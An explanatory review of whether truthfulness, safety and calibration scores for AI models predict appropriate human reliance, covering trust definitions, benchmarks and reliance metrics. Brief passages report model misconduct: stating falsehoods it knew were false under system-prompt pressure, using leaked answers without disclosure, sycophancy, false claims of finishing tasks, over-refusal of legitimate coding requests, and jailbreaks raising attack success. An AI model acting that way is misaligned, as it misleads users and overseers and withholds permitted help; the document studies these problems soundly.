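# Do trustworthiness scores for AI models predict appropriate human reliance?

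## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and outside evaluators test them for truthfulness, for safety, and for whether the confidence a model states matches how often it is right. Each test produces a model-side score, a number obtained with no user present. Research on human trust in automation is older and developed through studies of autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. It is about whether people rely on a machine when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. A model could score very well on truthfulness while its users still accept the few mistakes it makes. Finding out whether this happens requires distinguishing trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people often conflate in ordinary speech.

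A freelance translator asks a chatbot whether she may deduct the cost of a laptop that she also uses privately. The chatbot's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be relied on for this task, which depends on how well it handles her country's tax rules for the current year. Her trust is what she believes or feels about the chatbot. Her reliance is what she does with its answer, such as entering the deduction in her return straight away or first checking the rule on the tax office's website. Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can occur in any combination. She may have little trust in the chatbot but copy its answer because her return is due at midnight, or trust it highly but still check because the fine would be steep. She is also a non-expert, meaning that she could not reliably judge the answer without help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants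 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this is the usual situation, because people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know and so are badly placed to spot errors.

### From autopilots to chatbots

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, begins with examples of people relying on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

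In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named two failures of reliance on automation, misuse and disuse. They defined use as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. They also warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use which automation.

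Their explanation of disuse bears directly on scores. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault and sounds falsely in only 1% of healthy cases. The alarm would do very well in tests, but in the control room it would sound about eleven times per thousand checks, and ten of those alarms would be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to what she sees, but she will also miss the real fault. Predicting this requires knowing how often faults occur where the alarm is used, as well as the alarm's test results.

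Researchers now mostly use "overreliance" and "underreliance" for what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is an action rather than a feeling. In their example, a programmer overrelies by accepting a model's code that contains a security hole, whatever she thinks of the model.

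The definitions leave it somewhat unclear whether overreliance is a single event, accepting a wrong answer, or a habit. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe it as relying on a model beyond its capabilities, which is a judgement about a habit. If the translator's chatbot is right about tax 98 times in 100 and she can't tell which two answers are wrong, following it every time may be her best policy. She will still accept two wrong answers, and each counts as overreliance on the case-by-case definition. From here on, overreliance has this case-by-case sense, which is the one experiments can count, and it does not imply that the person was foolish.

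### Trust as an attitude

Researchers have defined trust as a belief, an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. They separate the two because workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the machine and a person's confidence in her own skill also affect whether she relies on it, and a researcher who defined trust as behaviour would attribute all of these effects to trust.

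Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the thing trusted. Philosophers and psychologists agree on this, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, and they agree too that it varies by task. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, go a step further and argue that it also varies by user. A system's accuracy on a given data set is a bare fact about the system. Whether that accuracy is high enough depends on who is asking. In their example, a novice might reasonably call a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85% accuracy because it beats her own judgement, while an expert would want 95%. They also imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so that two patients who both require 90% face, in effect, different systems. If they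 are right, a model-side score is evidence about trustworthiness and cannot be the same thing as trustworthiness, however carefully the test was built. (What the main truthfulness and safety benchmarks contain is a separate matter.)

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability in three ways. Calibration is how well a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Calibration in this sense describes the person, whereas model calibration is how well a model's own confidence matches how often it is right. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If a system ranges from hopeless to excellent and a person's trust moves only from "fairly high" to "high", her resolution is poor, even if her average level of trust is about right. Specificity is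 how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system or moments in time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some modes or subfunctions more than others. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including when a change of situation makes the system less capable.

A roughly correct level of trust in an autopilot is fairly useful, because the machine does a limited number of things in named, documented modes, and a trained pilot knows the conditions it was built for. Specificity still matters, since pilots can mistake one mode for another.

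A chatbot has no such list. It answers questions about tax, drug doses, divorce and long division in the same text box and in much the same tone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this generality can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides how uneven a model is across domains. Suppose the translator asks it a hundred questions, half about tax, where it is right 95% of the time, and half about medicines, where it is right 65% of the time. If she trusts every answer according to its overall accuracy of 80%, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she trusts it too little on tax and too much on medicines. Learning the overall figure more precisely would not help her.

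A single answer can be reliable in some parts and not in others. Jones and colleagues asked people which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a perfect miniature of the Earth the same size. A language model arguing for the correct answer repeatedly gave Mount Everest a height of about 0.15 millimetres at that scale, when the true figure is about 0.04. To rely on that answer well, someone would have had to accept the conclusion but not the arithmetic, which means judging how far to trust each part separately.

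### When trust and reliance part ways

Lee and See held that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", and later evidence mostly suggests a weaker link than that phrase implies. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both in the same people. On average the correlation was quite low, so people who reported more trust in a machine did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, so a trust questionnaire would have exaggerated how much people changed their behaviour.

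Experiments can also find that reliance changes without a detectable change in trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether a picture held more blue or orange squares, when the true split was 51 to 49. Each person gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then switch. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for half of the people and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings, taken every ten trials, showed no reliable change in either group, but people became somewhat more willing to switch to the aid's answer as it improved and less willing as it got worse. The effect was modest, since the two trends differed clearly from each other but neither was significant alone. It also may not mean that people noticed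 the aid changing. As an aid improves, more of its disagreements with a person occur on pictures that the person has misjudged, and those may be the ones the person was least sure about to begin with.

Jones and colleagues give the clearest example with a language model: most students followed an adviser that they rated low and had seen get four questions in a row wrong. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser that was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. When asked at the end how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, these students gave it 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 from students whose adviser had been right all four times. Yet on the fifth question, where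 the adviser always disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 61% of the time. The experimenters had picked the question each student was least sure of, so they expected some switching by chance, but they estimated this at about 40%. The students had no money at stake, which may have made them more willing to switch.

People may rely on an AI system even when they distrust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI a great deal despite distrusting it. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight self-reports cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that people have motives for using AI, such as privacy and convenience, that better accuracy would not change.

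Trust ratings only partly predict what people will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation, 0.425, between people's answers on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI system's advice. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants with lower trust also made more use of the underlying evidence.

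### What a score might predict

"Scores predict reliance" can therefore mean at least four things. As a model's score rises,

1. people report more trust in it, on average;
2. people follow its advice more often, on average;
3. joint accuracy rises, meaning that people answer more questions correctly with the model's help;
4. people become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and act on the difference.

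These can move in opposite directions. For example, an older model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and a newer one 90, with a user who gets the correct answer whenever she checks. She is careful with the older model and catches 15 of its 30 errors, so she ends up with 85 correct answers. She is less careful with the newer model and catches only one of its 10 errors, so she ends up with 91. Her joint accuracy, her reliance and very probably her trust have risen, but the share of errors she catches has fallen from one in two to one in ten. A study that measured only the first three would report an improvement and miss that drop.

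Appropriate reliance is the fourth claim, and evidence for the others does not establish it. Raees and Papangelis note that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well, so high joint accuracy may reflect mere compliance. Trust ratings are not a safe substitute either, since *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment on automated assistance, cites earlier findings that people's trust in automation may not predict whether they detect its failures. Which claim matters most depends on the use. Joint accuracy may be enough for a person who wants her tax return right on average, but not for someone whose job is to catch the model's errors.

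A score can reach a user as a published figure, through her experience of how often the model is right, or through cues in its answers, such as a stated doubt or a cited source. She may never see the figure or learn which answers were wrong, and the cues can mislead her. Schlicker and colleagues note that designers can give any system a human-like manner, which strongly raises perceived trustworthiness regardless of what the system can do.

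## What do truthfulness and safety scores measure?

To produce a model-side score, an evaluator sends a model a set of prompts, grades each response, and averages the grades. The grader is sometimes a person but more often another language model. Tests that share the label "truthfulness" or "safety" can differ greatly in their prompts and in what counts as a failure.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

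The best-known early test, *TruthfulQA* (2021), targets falsehoods that models learn by imitating human writing. Its 817 questions concern common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the multiple-choice version, a model's score is the share of questions on which it chooses the true answer. *TruthfulQA* warns that a strong result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain, so a high score does not show that a model will be truthful about, for example, tax rules for freelance translators.

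Later tests ask for short factual answers and count declined questions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's version, SimpleQA. Paid workers wrote 4,326 questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A question stayed in the set only if a second worker independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for being hard, a model that fails most of them may still be right about most things people ask.

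A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is marked incorrect, as is one that flatly names van Dijk. The expressed doubt could be useful to a reader, but it doesn't affect the grade.

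The table gives results, in percent, for four of the models that Wei and colleagues tested. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
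| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini have almost the same model-alone accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with no user present. But on 1,000 such questions, GPT-4o-mini would give 905 wrong answers and o1-mini 634. Almost all of the difference comes from questions that o1-mini declined to answer. A user whose question is declined has to search elsewhere, but a wrong answer may leave her much worse off, because as a non-expert she has no particular reason to start searching.

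The F-score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With C correct answers from A attempts at N questions, it equals 2C/(N + A). Wei and colleagues warn that this formula rewards guessing. An extra attempt with probability q of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2q to the numerator, so on average it raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore expect to raise it with any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. A one-point penalty reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a nine-point penalty, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models in the study were. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer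 harms the user, which the evaluator doesn't know.

Those are 2024 models, and newer ones do far better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of the test. The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers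 the other 9%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including those where the model admits it doesn't know. Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or a little over half, although only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by knowing very little and usually admitting it.

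A new model can also give users more wrong answers than its predecessor while its net score stays level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its model for vetted users, reports that the model declined fewer AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the change in its net score was within the margin of error.

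Some published scores are harder to interpret because the developer discloses little about the test. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the technical documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives barely any detail about the company's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of questions.

Truthfulness also differs from honesty, and whether Mythos 5.1 is more honest than its predecessors depends on the test. The MASK test elicits what a model believes, then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. For instance, it wrote that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, steered it that way. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false and judged it low-harm. In Anthropic's automated audit, however,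 it flattered users less than earlier models and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Safety tests usually count harmful responses to prompts that invite them. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. MLCommons maintains over 24,000 prompts per language and keeps half private so that developers cannot train on them. Each prompt gets one response, with no further conversation. A group of specialised language models then classifies each response by whether it violates a written standard, and people check a small sample (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

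The score is the percentage of responses that violate the standard. MLCommons grades a system by comparing its score with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two safest small models with openly available weights. If the reference score is 2%, a system gets "Very Good" at up to 1%, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% and "Poor" from 6%. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, 0.1%. If small models improve and the reference score falls to 1.5%, an unchanged system that violates the standard in 1% of responses drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

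The grades are also imprecise. The developers tuned the classifiers to miss few harmful responses, so the classifiers wrongly flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues report that the resulting error band can span several grades.

AILuminate doesn't test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines or money, though a reader might reasonably infer that from a grade of "Very Good". According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the category for specialised advice counts financial, medical or legal advice as a violation mainly when it comes without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out. A chatbot could give the translator the wrong deduction, tell her to consult a tax adviser, and still pass. The test is designed around users who have malicious intent or are at risk of self-harm, and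 who have at most moderate knowledge.

MLCommons acknowledges that the results have only negative predictive power, meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one does not establish safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier version listed ways it could create a false sense of safety, and that more emerged after they revised it. One gap is deliberate attack. Several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, an automated tool raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of refinement.

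A chatbot that refused every request would, in principle, earn "Excellent". Developers therefore run a second test with harmless requests on sensitive topics and count needless refusals. A model can improve on one test and get worse on the other. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused legitimate ones more often. A month later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on both measures. Mythos 5.1, released the same month, rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

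That last result was for the model without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website. Those instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Evaluators often test a model through its programming interface, so people who use the chatbot are using a somewhat different system from the one that was scored. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores from such tests are not a reliable guide to how the chatbot performs.

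Two earlier suites tried to cover trustworthiness more broadly. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and robustness to hostile input. TrustLLM (2024) compared 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Anyone who averages these results into one score assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but strength elsewhere doesn't help a user whose private data has leaked. The assumption matters in practice because training techniques aimed at improving one of these qualities consistently made others worse, according to Stanford HAI.

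### Confidence and calibration error

Wei and colleagues tested model calibration by measuring confidence in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and they asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high.

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

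ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 95% confidence and gets 40 (80%) right, a gap of 15 points. It gives 30 with 70% confidence and gets 21 (70%) right, so there is no gap. It gives the last 20 with 50% confidence and gets 9 (45%) right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.5 points.

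A second model also gets 70 of the 100 right but states 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, a perfect score, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check or, in Lee and See's terms, improve the resolution of her trust. Although the first model is overconfident, its confidence is more useful to her because she can start by checking its 50% answers.

The Brier score reflects this difference. In its simplest form, it is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The first model scores 0.204 and the second 0.210, which reverses their order. A developer who reports "better calibration" may mean either measure.

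### Do safety scores measure more than capability?

If models become more truthful and safer as they become more capable, separate scores for these qualities add little information. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores rise with capability across 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed, from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

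TruthfulQA scores had 81.2% agreement with capability. The average agreement between two capability tests was 67.5%, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. Its agreement with training computation was even higher, at 83.1%, although the paper *TruthfulQA* had predicted that making models larger would probably not be enough to fix the failures it measures. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, had 82.2% agreement with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that tests like these make it easy to present gains in capability as gains in safety, which they call "safetywashing".

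Tests of how models behave gave different results. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −66.8%. The correlation with capability was −37.3% on one bias test. For calibration, the correlation with accuracy depended on the measure. It was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for a measure closely related to ECE. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was higher in chat models than in the base models they are built from.

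A score that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful to a user, since a model that is more often right is more often worth following. But someone who already knows a model is among the most capable learns little from its TruthfulQA result. The analysis covers models that are now old, and some of its patterns may not persist. Anthropic reports less sycophancy in both Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models, so developers may be able to train away the link between capability and sycophancy. Other recent results still fit the broader finding that some kinds of honesty do not improve with capability. For example, Mythos 5.1 outperforms its predecessor on most capability tests but does worse on MASK.

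### Scores built from human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The platform names the models only after the vote. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, where a larger gap between two models means the higher-rated one wins more often.

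Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting on reputation, but it doesn't make them check facts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) includes instructions for a language model judge to identify and correct mistakes before it decides. Human visitors can vote for any reason, and those who asked a question because they didn't know the answer can't reliably choose the correct one. Developers also train models on this kind of human approval.

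Style control estimates how much votes depend on presentation. It uses a statistical model to predict each vote from the two AI models being compared and the differences in length and formatting between their responses, then rates the AI models on what length and formatting do not explain. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 795 votes on ten models and a reference model. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten from 365 points to 208. On the Elo scale used in chess, this would lower the top model's expected share of wins against the bottom one from about 89% to 77%. Lists and bold text had larger effects than length, and headings had no effect.

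The correction is imperfect. Even after it, models that gave longer answers tended to rate higher, with a correlation of 0.72. It may also remove some real quality, because a list can make an answer clearer. The ratings also reflect competence to a fair degree. In *RSI Arena*, they had a correlation of 0.73 with progress on benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues found 62.1% agreement between Chatbot Arena ratings and capability.

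*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. It concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That conclusion is too strong given the leaderboards' correlations with benchmarks, though persuasiveness is surely part of what the leaderboards measure. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) shows that arbitrary votes can also shift the rankings.

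### Which answers are wrong, and would anyone notice?

Fable 5.2 gets about 12 in 100 AA-Omniscience questions wrong, but a user can't tell from that rate whether a particular answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by field and MLCommons by hazard, which helps with what Lee and See call specificity, but the score for a field such as law is still an average over many questions.

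These scores also don't reflect how easy an error is to spot. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 tax questions right. The first one makes glaring mistakes, such as claiming a deduction larger than the price of a laptop or applying a rule from the wrong country. The second one gives thresholds that were correct two years ago. A user would catch most of the first chatbot's errors and hardly any of the second's. Their scores are still identical, because the grader has the reference answers and can spot both kinds of error equally easily.

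One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to what a user can see. It gives a model coding tasks whose solutions are already in the files and checks whether the model's final message discloses where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. No programmer took part, so the test cannot show how many would have suspected anything.

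## How is appropriate reliance measured?

To learn whether users would notice a model's errors, researchers have to show people its answers and record what they do next. A person's final answer alone doesn't show whether they relied on the model. If the chatbot tells the translator to deduct half the price of her laptop and she does, she may have followed its advice, or she may have known the rule already. Most researchers therefore use a two-stage experiment, borrowed from studies of how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question alone, sees the model's advice, and then answers the question again.

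### Switching and keeping

The formulas now in common use come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They leave out every question on which the participant's first answer already matches the advice, because repeating an answer doesn't reveal whether she relied on the model or on herself. On a yes/no question, that leaves four outcomes:

- a correct switch, when her first answer was wrong and she adopts the right advice;
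- a wrongly kept answer, when her first answer was wrong and she rejects the right advice (underreliance);
- a correctly kept answer, when her first answer was right and she rejects the wrong advice;
- a wrong switch, when her first answer was right and she adopts the wrong advice (overreliance).

Two rates summarise them:

Reliance on correct advice = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + wrongly kept answers)

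Self-reliance = correctly kept answers ÷ (correctly kept answers + wrong switches)

Someone who adopts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. A high value on one of them therefore says nothing about whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two by dividing the share of right advice that people adopt by the share of wrong advice that they adopt:

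Appropriate reliance ratio = reliance on correct advice ÷ (1 − self-reliance)

A ratio of 1 means people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. The higher the ratio, the more selective they are.

The ratio can change how a result looks. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 100 people who received advice without explanations judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They adopted 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.05, so they were mostly sticking to their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues took the participants' self-reliance of 72%, the share of wrong advice they rejected, as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who received ordinary advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from the US law-school admission test were much more willing to switch than those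 in the hotel-review experiment, but they were hardly more selective, with a ratio of 1.17.

The ratio doesn't show how much advice a person adopts. A person who adopts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, and so does a person who adopts 2% and 1%, even though the second person gets almost no benefit from the model.

### Two models and one user

Suppose the translator works through a long list of yes/no tax questions with model A and disagrees with it on 100 of them. Model A is right in 60 of the 100. She adopts its answer in 48 of those (80%) and keeps her own in 24 of the 40 where it is wrong (60%). She then does the same with model B, which is right in 80 of 100 disagreements. She is exactly as selective as before, adopting 80% of the right answers and rejecting 60% of the wrong ones.

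| Out of 100 disagreements | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 48 of 60 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 24 of 40 | 12 of 20 |
| Wrong advice adopted | 16 | 8 |
| Correct in the end | 72 | 76 |
| Correct if she accepts everything | 60 | 80 |

With model A, she gets 12 more answers right by being selective than she would by blindly accepting the advice. With model B, she gets four fewer right, because she gains 12 answers by rejecting wrong advice but loses 16 by rejecting correct advice. Blind acceptance is therefore more accurate than her selectivity with the better model, B, even though it catches no errors.

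Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition. Selective use beats the model alone when

self-reliance × cases of wrong advice > (1 − reliance on correct advice) × cases of right advice.

At the translator's rates, the two sides are equal when the model is right in 75% of disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing between how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they take advice in general. People gain by taking more of the AI's advice when it is much better than they are and by rejecting more when it is worse.

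Similarly, participants in the study by Bo and colleagues answered 36% of the law-school questions correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. The researchers made the advice right half the time, so people who copied all of it would have got about 50%.

The 75% in this example is the model's accuracy on questions where it disagrees with the user, which benchmarks don't report. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes/no questions and the translator on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the model is right on 27 of those, or 79%, just past the tipping point. Both are wrong on another 3, which the two-stage formulas leave out. *TruthfulQA*'s questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. If the model repeats misconceptions that she holds, they will share more errors, and the formulas will cover even fewer of the model's mistakes.

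Counting correct answers treats all errors as equally bad. But the translator might miss a deduction she was entitled to if she rejects a right answer, and might be fined if she accepts a wrong one. Suppose an accepted model error is c times as bad as a rejected right answer. Using model B selectively leaves her with 8 accepted errors and 16 rejected right answers, for a total harm of 8c + 16. Accepting every answer leaves her with 20 accepted errors, for a total harm of 20c. Selective use is better when 8c + 16 is less than 20c, which requires only that an accepted error be more than a third worse than a rejected right answer (c > 4/3).

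For model A, the threshold is 1/2. For a model that is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, it would be a little over 6. As models improve, the same selectivity is worthwhile only when accepted errors are more serious, unless people also get better at recognising them. This example optimistically assumes that the translator stays as selective with the better model, when she could easily become less careful.

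To rely on a model selectively, a person must also be able to recognise its errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model.

### Following too often, or on the wrong questions

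*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that grading each decision by its outcome leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people do better with an AI than alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers grade the same decisions one by one, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

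Their alternative separates how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it on the right questions. It compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same question and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible. For example, suppose that 70 of the translator's 100 disagreements with Model B concern long-standing tax rules, where B is right 68 times, and 30 concern rules that changed this year, where B is right 12 times.

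1. The baseline is the result of the better fixed policy, always following B or never following it. Here it is 80 correct answers.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result. She follows B on the long-standing rules and keeps her own answer on the changed ones, which gives 68 + 18 = 86. She follows B 70 times.
3. The translator follows B 72 times, adopting 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow B exactly 72 times would average 85.6.
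4. The translator gets 76. Of the ten correct answers that separate her from the benchmark, 0.4 are reliance loss, from following B slightly too often. The other 9.6 are discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here six answers, to compare different experiments. Separating the losses matters because they have different remedies. The translator could recover less than half an answer by learning B's overall accuracy more exactly, and most of the rest by learning that B is weak on recently changed rules.

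The framework also redefines "overreliance" as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Someone who followed B exactly 70 times would neither overrely nor underrely, even if she chose badly when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people judge hotel reviews with an AI that was far better than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using people's judgements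 as well as the AI's, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a person and an AI together outperforming the AI alone.

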